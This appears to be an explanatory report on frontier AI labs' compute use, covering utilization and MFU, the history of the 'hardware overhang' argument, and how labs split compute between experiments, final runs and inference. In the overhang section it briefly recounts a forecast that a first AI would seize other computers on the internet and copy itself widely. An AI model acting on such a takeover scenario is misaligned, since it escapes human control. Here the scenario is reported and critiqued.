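# Full compute use at AI labs and the cost of redirecting it to a new method

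## What it means for a lab's compute to be fully used

Compute means the calculating capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation a job takes. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, own or rent hundreds of thousands of chips and still run short. This affects how fast AI progress could speed up, because a lab that discovered a much better way to train or run its models would need chips for it, and nearly all of its chips would already be in use.

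Suppose a researcher at such a lab finds a training method that reaches the usual result with a third of the usual compute, and small tests have gone well. The lab's 100,000 chips are all busy training the next model, running other people's experiments, or serving customers. The researcher can ask the lab to redirect compute, which means taking it from its present use and giving it to the new method. The opportunity cost is the value of the best use the lab gives up. Or the researcher can look for spare capacity, which is compute the new method could have without stopping work of comparable value. Most of the apparent slack in published utilization figures for AI chips, which are often as low as 20% or 40%, is useless to a new project, for reasons that depend on what "used" means.

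### Chips, jobs and the compute multiplier

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does the multiplications and additions in a neural network. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) derives that figure from the chip's design, which has 132 processors that each do 4,096 operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

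A cluster is a large group of chips with fast connections between them, so that thousands can work on one job. Meta described one in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on a family of language models. Each server held eight GPUs, two servers made a rack, 192 racks made a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods made a cluster of about 24,000. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 of these GPUs. Companies' whole fleets have since grown far larger. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) put one company's total at nearly 1.44 million.

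Labs use these machines for three broad kinds of work: final training runs, experiments and inference. A final training run is the large run that produces a released model. Experiments prepare for it through trial runs, tests of ideas and the generation of synthetic data. Experiments cost more in total than final runs at the companies examined in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Inference is running a trained model for customers or the lab's own staff.

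A new method here means an algorithm, architecture or training procedure that gets more capability from the same compute. Its compute multiplier, *m*, is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. In the researcher's case, *m* = 3. If the old method took 30,000 chips for 90 days, or 2.7 million chip-days, the new one takes 900,000 chip-days, which is 30,000 chips for 30 days or 10,000 chips for 90 days.

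Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the multiplier of the methods in use, so a new method raises it only on the chips that use the method. If a lab moves 10,000 of its 100,000 chips to a method with a multiplier of 3, its effective compute goes from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 90,000 + (3 × 10,000) = 120,000. It would reach 300,000 only if the method applied to the work on every chip, and a training method doesn't raise the effective compute of chips that are serving customers.

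Even a threefold saving in arithmetic may not be a threefold saving in chip time. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) sets out the relation for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each piece of text. If *F* is the useful FLOP needed to reach a target and *R* is the useful FLOP that a GPU actually completes per hour, then the GPU-hours needed are

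*H = F / R*.

If a method cuts *F* to a third but its operations run at half the old speed, *H* falls to two thirds, so the multiplier on the lab's schedule is 1.5. This is a realistic worry, because two methods with the same FLOP count can differ in how much data they move between memory and processor and in how much communication they need between chips.

### Three senses of "full"

A chip is assigned if it has an owner and a plan for its use, and occupied if a job is running on it. A job can occupy a chip without using it efficiently. Engineers measure this efficiency as model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chip's peak arithmetic capacity that goes into useful work on the model.

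Suppose all of the lab's 100,000 chips are assigned, but jobs are running on only 90% of them, at an MFU of 40%. Then 10,000 chips have no job running, and the other 90,000 do as much useful arithmetic as 36,000 would at their theoretical peak. It is accurate to call this cluster full, because every chip is assigned, and also to call it 36% used, because it does 36% of the arithmetic it could in theory. People arguing about whether labs have slack often mistakenly use the second description to rebut the first.

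Google's engineers measure their fleet in a similar way. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiply three fractions:

- scheduling goodput, the share of the fleet's chip-time in which jobs hold all the chips they need at once;
- runtime goodput, the share of that time in which the job makes progress that it manages to save;
- program goodput, the ideal running time of the program at peak speed divided by its actual running time.

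The factors in Google's formula correspond only loosely to assigned, occupied and efficient, because the formula doesn't cover who has a claim on a chip. But these three measures also multiply together, and each has its own causes and remedy.

### Assigned: quotas and queues

The best public job records from a large lab's research machines come from Meta. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 11 months of work on two clusters, with 16,000 and 8,000 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. The records cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. Each project has a quota of GPUs. Researchers submit jobs to a queue, and a scheduling program sets each job's priority using factors including the project's allocation and how long the job has waited. Once a job has run for two hours, a higher-priority job can displace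 it, and no job may run for more than seven days. Meta's engineers describe both clusters as fully loaded and treat any downtime as a major event because the queue grows so quickly.

A cluster can have more GPUs assigned than it contains. In the production clusters that *FlexPipe* (2025) covers, which serve models to users, GPU subscriptions averaged 216% of the GPUs that existed. This works as long as subscribers don't all need their GPUs at once, just as airlines can oversell seats because some passengers don't turn up. Anthropic has also had to manage peaks in customer demand. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) describes how the company made use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more heavily against subscribers' limits, to push demand into hours when it had spare capacity.

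When every chip at a lab is assigned, someone has decided how to use each one. Those decisions may not all be good, and the lab's leaders can overrule them to give chips to a researcher with a new method.

### Occupied: why chips stand empty while jobs wait

Meta's two fully loaded clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilization. Kokolis and colleagues left MFU out of their analysis, so these figures are best read as occupancy. On average, about a sixth of the capacity was therefore empty while jobs waited in the queue.

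GPUs can sit idle while jobs wait, largely because a large training job needs all of its chips at the same time and close together. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) shows this in a simulation built on real job records. For 90 minutes, the job at the head of the queue could not start, even though the cluster had more idle GPUs than it required. The job needed more than 30 completely empty servers, and only 20 to 30 were available. Under most of the scheduling rules tested, another 60 to 80 servers were partly full, with a few idle GPUs in each. Utilization stayed between 80% and 90% throughout. A scheduler that moved running jobs to clear whole servers cut the total blocking time to about ten minutes, so this kind of waste can be partly avoided.

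*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a similar finding from the Chinese company Alibaba, where many GPUs were idle but they were scattered across machines, lacked matching CPUs, were in the wrong part of the network, or were reserved. Operators also leave some capacity unused on purpose. At Google, scheduling goodput exceeds 95% for jobs of every size, but Wongpanich and colleagues note that some machines may stay underused so that urgent jobs can start easily.

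Failures also take up some of a cluster's compute. In Meta's larger cluster, 60% of jobs ran to completion, 24% failed and 10% were stopped to make room for higher-priority jobs. Hardware faults hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of running time, because large jobs are more likely to fail this way. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, and its restarts pushed other jobs off their machines 548 times.

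Large training runs lose some time to interruptions. Meta counted 466 during 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model, or about one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or configuration changes. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the other 419. The run still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, because software handled nearly all of the restarts and people had to step in significantly only three times.

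Two other runs suggest that less time is being lost to failures. Meta's earlier OPT-175B run, on 992 GPUs, lost 56% of its total time to them, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report up to 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. But Kokolis and colleagues project that failures will become more frequent as jobs grow, from one every 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs to one about every 14 minutes on 131,072, unless the hardware or the recovery software improves.

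A well-run, overbooked cluster thus achieves about 90% occupancy. The other 10% consists of small groups of idle GPUs, standby machines and jobs that are restarting. Researchers can and do run small tests on the idle GPUs. More than 40% of the jobs on Meta's larger cluster used a single GPU. But nobody can assemble a large training run from these small groups without first moving other people's work.

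### Efficiently used: model FLOP utilization

The calculation of MFU starts from a rule of thumb. Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the six as a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, plus twice as much work in the backward pass that adjusts the model. There is a further term for the attention mechanism, which grows with the length of the text. MFU is then

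MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second.

For the Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, six FLOP per parameter comes to 2.4 trillion FLOP per token. At its peak, an H100 could process about 400 tokens per second. In Meta's main configuration, each chip ran at 400 trillion FLOP per second, or roughly 165 tokens per second, for an MFU of 41%.

Other published figures vary widely. The high figures include those for ByteDance's MegaScale system, cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and for the much smaller runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Several recent figures are low, including those in *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian open model, and in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

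| Training run or fleet | Chips | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance models | 128 H100s | 56% | *Deep Ignorance* |
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 GPUs | 55.2% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| 608 production training jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100s each | 25.1% on average | Pedersen and colleagues |
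| EngGPT2, 23-day phase | up to 512 GPUs | 21% on average, 31% at best | *EngGPT2* |
| Beam, pretraining | B300s | 21% in steady running, 18% with restart warm-up | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Nvidia's internal clusters, two weeks | whole fleet | about 20% | Pedersen and colleagues |

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently, and the theoretical peak used to calculate MFU keeps changing, so this record doesn't show that engineers are getting worse at their jobs. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips that mixed 16-bit arithmetic with faster 8-bit and 4-bit formats. For some periods the engineers switched to 16-bit only. Each chip still completed about the same number of operations per second, but MFU rose because the theoretical peak for 16-bit arithmetic is lower.

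The numerator can be wrong too. One 288-GPU job reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best in Nvidia's fleet, but counters on the chips showed 25.58%. The training software had overcounted the model's arithmetic by a factor of about three, and a correct count gave 18.45%. Nvidia's fleet average is also limited, because only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU. Nvidia's engineers consider a range of 35–50% healthy.

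Labs can't close all of the gap to 100%. Even on the large matrix multiplications that suit it best, an H100 achieves about 794.5 of its nominal 989 trillion FLOP per second, according to an engineering handbook that *Deep Ignorance* cites. The 56% utilization in the table is 70% of that achievable rate. Much of the rest of the gap comes from coordination between chips. Chips that share a model have to exchange results, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates this overhead at 10–15% with 64 GPUs. If the model's layers sit on different chips in a chain, the later chips are idle at the start of each batch and the earlier ones at the end. These idle periods, known as pipeline bubbles, waste another 15–25% with a chain of four.

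Other kinds of work have a lower MFU than pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, spends much of its time generating text one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units largely idle. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but the appendix to their analysis uses 1–10% for reinforcement learning, which suggests how uncertain these inputs are. They also expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

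### Why inefficiency is not a reserve

At an MFU of 40%, the unused 60% is spread across all 90,000 occupied chips in the example. Each chip pauses many times a second to wait for data from memory or results from neighboring chips. The lab therefore can't hand that 60% to the researcher with the new method as a separate set of chips.

A second training job can make little use of those pauses, because the first job fills the chip's memory. Wan and colleagues note that the popular Adam training algorithm alone keeps records that take six times as much memory as the model's weights. The lab also can't remove some of the chips and run the rest harder, because training at this scale is synchronous, which means every chip has to finish a step before any can begin the next. In the Llama 3 run, the failure of a single GPU could force the whole job to restart.

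Engineers can shrink the gap by improving the training job itself. Nvidia's researchers found a model for robots training on 256 H100s at suspiciously low efficiency, and traced the problem to a debugging option left on by mistake, which made the chips stop for extra checks at every exchange of data. When the option was turned off, utilization rose 2.5 times. ByteDance's engineers started two large production runs with simple code and kept replacing it while the models trained. By the end, MFU was 1.25 times its starting level for a conventional model and 1.58 times for a mixture-of-experts model.

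Speeding up a run does free capacity. If a whole run went 1.58 times faster, it would end after 63% of the planned time, and its chips would then be available for other work. Over a year, such gains are very valuable. But the capacity becomes available only when the run ends, after weeks or months of specialist work, and other projects are already waiting to use it. The lab also had every reason to do that work before anyone discovered a new method.

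The new method will need the same kind of labor. ByteDance's larger gain came on the less familiar architecture, where its engineers had to write many of the optimizations themselves. A method that nobody has run at scale probably starts with a low *R* in the formula above, so the researcher's threefold saving may be closer to twofold, or less, until engineers have optimized the new method too.

### Why figures from ordinary companies say little about frontier labs

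Much lower numbers appear in the press, for example in Sherman's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (2026). Huxiu's *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether 90% of AI chips go to waste, cites a survey in which more than 75% of companies stayed below 70% GPU utilization even at peak load.

Such figures may well be right for the companies concerned. Rickard, in *The Truth About GPU Utilization*, thinks that utilization under 50% is normal in almost any organization, because firms can't buy hardware at the moment they need it and so buy enough for peak demand, departments guard the hardware they have, and the available jobs don't fit the available machines. He makes an exception for training jobs, which are a large part of what a frontier lab does.

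Job records support his claim. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares a cluster for developing language models with PAI, a general-purpose cluster at Alibaba. Median GPU utilization was 99% in the language-model cluster and 4% in PAI. GPU utilization here is the share of time a chip is running anything at all. It doesn't measure how much arithmetic the chip does, so a chip can show 99% utilization with an MFU of 40%. Utilization also depends on job size. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster dedicated to a single language-model project, jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median utilization of 98.4%, while small jobs spent most of their time below 20%.

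Huxiu's article contains one claim about a frontier lab. It quotes the head of an AI infrastructure company, who said on a podcast that labs like xAI may use less than 10% of their GPUs. The article treats the 10% as an MFU and describes the other 90% as idle, which conflates two of the senses of "full". An MFU of 10% would be poor, but a lab could have one that low while running a job on every chip.

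xAI, now part of SpaceX, did have trouble filling one of its sites. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that delays in communication and mismatched chips kept the company from joining its Colossus 1 data center to its others. It rented the site to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month.

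## The older scenario: idle hardware waiting for the right software

Before AI labs ran short of chips, people forecasting human-level AI often worried that a researcher would find the right program in a world already full of cheap computers, and that copies of it would soon be running on a great many of them. An idle-hardware overhang is a stock of unused or easily diverted hardware that powerful AI software could run on as soon as it exists. Most writers use the terms "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang", though not always with the same meaning.

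### Where the idea came from

For decades, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every 18 months, a trend that is one version of Moore's law. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes a forecast that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and others based on this trend. They expected machines more powerful than a human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and somebody to write human-level software for them within two decades after that, which put human-level AI before 2060. The "singularity" of the title is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

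Critics of the forecast mostly attacked the step from hardware to software, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their conference talk, points out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps the rare insights that AI needs have to come one after another. In that case 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten, because each experiment depends on the result of the last.

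If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need roughly the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little money left for a second copy, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as people build machines. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving for years after it is good enough. Suppose the hardware needed to run one human-level program costs $1 million when it first becomes available, and the program arrives 15 years later. If computing power per dollar doubles ten times in those years, $1 million will then buy enough for 1,024 copies. Sandberg concluded that an early intelligence explosion would be fairly gradual and a late one very sharp, which implies that people who expect the software to take longer should also expect a more sudden jump.

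Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made a similar point about delay, quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). Tallinn thought every year without the algorithm added to the overhang, so the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. Tallinn also expected it to find an internet full of other computers to take over, which is a separate assumption because hardware that an AI can seize need not be idle or for rent. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" and expected that AIs copied across the available hardware could soon outnumber people. They too assumed that the algorithms would be much harder to get than the machines.

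The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide audience in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a guide written for an online reading group, gives the equation at the center of Bostrom's argument:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably be low for hardware, because a project whose program had just reached human level could buy more machines. If the program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware.

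Bostrom was more cautious about this than later users of the term often are. He allowed that the first human-level AI might already fill a supercomputer, which would make it far more expensive to run in many copies. The book also describes how, as digital workers fill the world's computers, investors in a competitive market would bid for the machines until running one more copy cost about as much as the copy could earn. This scenario, in which hardware has a price, fits the present situation better than the overhang does.

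*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research project AI Impacts, gives what is probably the clearest short definition. There is an overhang if, by the time anyone develops the software for powerful AI, enough hardware already exists to run many such systems. As soon as one system exists, a large number probably will too. If the software comes before the hardware is cheap, the first systems are expensive and stay rare. The definition requires only that people can repurpose the hardware, not that it be idle, and it leaves open what repurposing would cost.

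### The premises, and a million idle chips

The argument in these texts comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Hardware becomes cheap and plentiful before anyone can build powerful AI.
2. The only missing piece is software.
3. The software arrives suddenly, so that a program that was not much use becomes a powerful one within a short time.
4. Whoever has the software can quickly divert existing hardware to it.
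5. Therefore one powerful system becomes many almost at once.

Suppose a program needs 1,000 chips to do the work of one skilled researcher, and the world has a million idle chips. The number of copies that can start is the number of idle chips divided by the chips per copy:

1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000 copies.

Each copy can work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, so the thousand copies do the work of 4,200 people. Nobody has to build a chip or stop another job. The only delay is the time it takes to get access to the machines, copy the files and start the program.

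The number of copies depends on how many chips the program needs and how many are idle. If a program needs 500,000 chips, the same stock can run only two copies. If other work occupies 95% of the million chips, 50,000 are idle, and the owner of the smaller program can start 50 copies before someone else's job has to stop. The result also depends on how suddenly the software arrives. If it improved gradually, weaker versions would have been worth running in earlier years, and people would already have put them on the idle chips. The final improvement would then make the existing copies better, which could still matter a great deal, but there would be no idle chips left for new copies.

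Chess offers some evidence that old hardware can be more capable than anyone realized. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke found that the modern chess program Stockfish can run on an ordinary 1994 processor, the 486-DX4, and play at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By this estimate, better algorithms reduced the compute needed about a hundredfold, equivalent to ten years of hardware progress. But chess programmers found those improvements over many years, so the case supports the premise that capable hardware can lack the right software, but gives little support to the premise that such software arrives suddenly. Chess may also be a poor guide to current AI, since hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks scale down less well to slow hardware.

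Readers of Bostrom soon objected that the first and third premises fit together badly. One member of the 2014 reading group found it surprising that a project would reach human level on very little hardware. If hardware was cheap, useful and able to make up for some of the software's weakness, the member reasoned, the project would surely have bought more already. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly argues that any AI that showed promise would already be running near the limit of the hardware its makers could get, and that assuming otherwise means assuming researchers would pass up available gains.

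Another member of the group suggested in response that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it doesn't work at all until the last piece is in place, and that extra hardware doesn't help before then. The same person conceded that anyone who argues this has to explain why progress should come in such a jump. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, describe such a case, in which a single discovery that takes almost no resources to implement activates the latent potential of existing systems. They think this is possible but would find it quite surprising, since the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the Human Genome Project all required large-scale engineering.

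Events have so far gone mostly as the objectors expected. Neural networks improved with more compute at each stage, and companies had good reason to buy hardware as they went along. A future discovery could still suddenly get far more from the same chips, but those chips would already be in use.

### Several meanings of overhang

The word is now used well beyond this scenario. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that people avoid the term or define it each time. It reports that the writer's friends gave different definitions of "hardware overhang", most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this meaning as useless, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. It suggests defining overhang instead as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

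One commenter wanted to keep a version of the common meaning, because it seems important to know whether AI developers are one or a few easily found insights away from building human-level AI with much less compute than today's largest runs. In this version, the overhang comes from an efficient algorithm that nobody has found. The commenter distinguished this from the room for improvement left once the first human-level AI could help find algorithms that get more intelligence from the same compute. Bostrom used the term for what happens after AI reaches human level, so, as the commenter noted, the scaling-up definition has little to do with the original debate.

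The idea also comes up in debates about pausing AI development. If developers stop large training runs for some years while factories keep making chips, the hardware piles up, and whoever starts again can make a much larger leap than was possible before. The same reasoning underlies Tallinn's remark about years without the algorithm, except that the delay there comes from a long search rather than a pause.

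An imaginary world shows how much these meanings differ. It has 10 million AI chips, all in use. The largest training run takes 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days, and its developer could rent another 100,000 chips within a few months. Human-level AI would take 2 billion chip-days with known methods and 1 million with an undiscovered method. Each copy of the finished system would run on 1,000 chips.

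| Meaning of "overhang" | What to compare | Is there one? |
|---|---|---|
| Idle hardware is waiting for the software | No idle chips, against 1,000 needed per copy | No |
| Enough hardware already exists | 10 million chips, against the chip-days needed | With known methods, only if every chip worked on it for 200 days; with the undiscovered method, easily |
| The largest runs could quickly be scaled up | 200,000 chips soon, against 100,000 now | A small one, twofold |
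| An efficient algorithm remains to be found | 2 billion chip-days, against 1 million | A huge one, 2,000-fold |
| Hardware piles up during a pause | 90 million chips after two years if the stock triples each year, against 10 million now | Not yet; ninefold after the pause |

People who agree on every number in this table could still disagree about whether the world has an overhang. The undiscovered algorithm is the case closest to that of a lab with a new method. Its compute multiplier would be 2,000, and the lab could train the system in 100 days on 10,000 chips, a tenth of what its largest run already uses. Taking those chips from other work would be a modest sacrifice. But running a thousand copies of the system would require a million chips, ten times as many as the largest training run uses, and all of them are already in use.

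A training run does free its own chips when it ends, and the 100,000 from the largest run could run 100 copies. Another commenter on the LessWrong post lists this gap between the compute needed to build an AI and the compute needed to run it as one meaning of "overhang". But the lab will already have plans for those chips too, usually for the next model.

The ninefold growth in the row about a pause is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because manufacturers would probably make fewer chips if a pause reduced demand. The chips that pile up while training has stopped are not necessarily idle either, since their owners can use them to serve customers with existing models. Policy could also affect how fast hardware accumulates. Sandberg, worried about a late and sudden explosion, mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as one conceivable precaution, though it was hard to see who would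 want to do it.

The most useful comment in the discussion for a lab's decisions may be a short reply that recommends looking at how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use if it wanted, and ignoring the world's total supply. In the table's hypothetical world, the total is 10 million chips, but the developer can access 200,000.

### How the slack ran out

One meaning that second commenter lists is how far AI is from being the most valuable use of compute. When AI is a minor use, its developers can expand by outbidding other users. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, describes AI's recent history in roughly these terms. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games. Chip factories could shift capacity from other products to GPUs, and designers could adapt the GPUs to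 neural networks. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work already took place on computers, where AI could reach it.

Newman uses "overhang" for all of this untapped potential, not just idle machines. The hardware part was mostly manufacturing capacity, so it was slower to exploit than the older scenario supposed. A program can copy itself onto an idle chip in minutes, but a factory has to make a new chip, and a data center then has to install and power it. Even so, Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022 and now doubles every seven months. Both figures can be right only if growth was faster in the early years, because doubling every seven months from January 2022 to May 2026 would produce only about 170-fold growth.

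By May 2026 the overhang had given way to what Newman calls a compute crunch, with demand rising faster than supply. The main cause was the spread of AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. Software engineers often run many of them at once. Providers tightened their usage limits or began to charge by use. The rental price of the four-year-old H100 chip had been falling, as expected for aging hardware, but then began to rise sharply.

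AI also has less hardware left to take from other industries. Newman cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use a majority of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Laptops and phones need memory too, and their prices have risen. When AI used a small part of chip production, its buyers could double their orders with little effect on anyone else. Once AI uses half, doubling its share would take all of the output, and after that it could grow only as fast as chip production does.

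Other sources also provide evidence of the shortage. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that several frontier labs were worried that spring that they might have bought too little compute. Only months before, people had been talking about a bubble and spending that companies would regret. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% early in the year.

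The world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of them. The other chips were also in use, probably by smaller developers, people running openly available models, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements, among others. Epoch AI explicitly warns against treating this capacity as free. A lab with a remarkable new method could rent some of it by outbidding the present users, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing.

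That route narrows as the leading labs grow. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings each year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third annually and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they can hardly expand faster than the world makes chips.

### What it costs to divert a chip

Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per chip-hour and a busy chip earns its owner $2 an hour. If a million chips are idle, running one copy of the program on 1,000 of them costs about $880,000 a year in electricity, and the owners give up no revenue. If a copy produces more than $880,000 a year in value, it makes sense to start all 1,000 copies at once.

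If every chip is busy, the owners of those 1,000 chips would give up about $17.5 million in the same year. A copy that does the work of one good researcher is very unlikely to be worth that much. The new program may still displace the old work if it is good enough, or if engineers can make it run on fewer chips, but it has to be worth more than the work it displaces. The chips with the least valuable jobs switch first, so each further copy has to displace more valuable work, much as Bostrom expected for a market in digital workers.

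A lab that tries a new method on idle chips pays only to run them. If the chips are already in use, the lab also loses the work they would otherwise have done, starting from the first hour, before the new method has produced anything.

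## Where frontier labs' compute goes

When a lab moves a chip to a new method, it gives up the work the chip was doing. Labs publish little about how they divide their compute, so outsiders estimate it from leaked accounts, stock-market filings and the electrical power of data centers. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI. In all of them, final training runs use a small part of the total, while experiments and inference use nearly all the rest.

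### Research, final runs and customers

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, which covers experiments and final runs, and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI took these figures from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024.

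Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5. Satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona helped to put the size of its cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. The (geometric) middle of each range gives

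63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

For most other models there was better evidence about the amount of calculation than about the cluster. Denain and Wu give the conversion:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, an earlier and smaller model. Such a run takes about 22 million H100-hours at an MFU of 25%, which cost $45 million at $2 an hour. All the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute.

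Final runs' share of R&D compute is uncertain, but only very large errors would overturn the conclusion. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, its R&D spending was $6 billion and the share falls to 8%. If every estimate for GPT-4.5 is set to the top of its range, the model cost about $1.2 billion, and final runs still took only about a quarter of R&D compute.

Figures for 2025 are less detailed. OpenAI's compute bill rose to a reported $16.3 billion, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts R&D at about $8 billion, or half. Anthropic's split was about 60% R&D and 40% inference, based on estimates that Epoch AI calls somewhat speculative. Epoch AI derived the R&D figure from a press report that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models. The inference figure comes from a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, which leaves $2.7 billion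 as the cost of serving customers, and it treats all of that cost as compute.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | no estimate |
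| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu matched a year of each company's R&D spending with the models it released one quarter later, since the spending comes before the release. (Their periods therefore differ slightly from those in the table.)

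MiniMax's share may be higher because a company behind the frontier can skip some exploration. It can read what the leaders publish, or learn that something is possible and aim for it. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

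The difference may also be an artifact of one model, MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the money spent developing them. The explanation about followers is plausible but weakly supported, since it rests on three companies and such wide ranges.

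The remaining 90% or so of R&D compute is everything except the final runs of released models. It includes ordinary experiments as well as large models that a company trained but never released, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used 32,000 H100s. Because experiments use chips less efficiently, the final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

Labs have begun to release a few figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes regular reports on how labs allocate compute and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July, and research driven by AI systems took about 12%. These shares divide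 research by its purpose and by who carries it out, so they don't show how compute is split between experiments and final runs.

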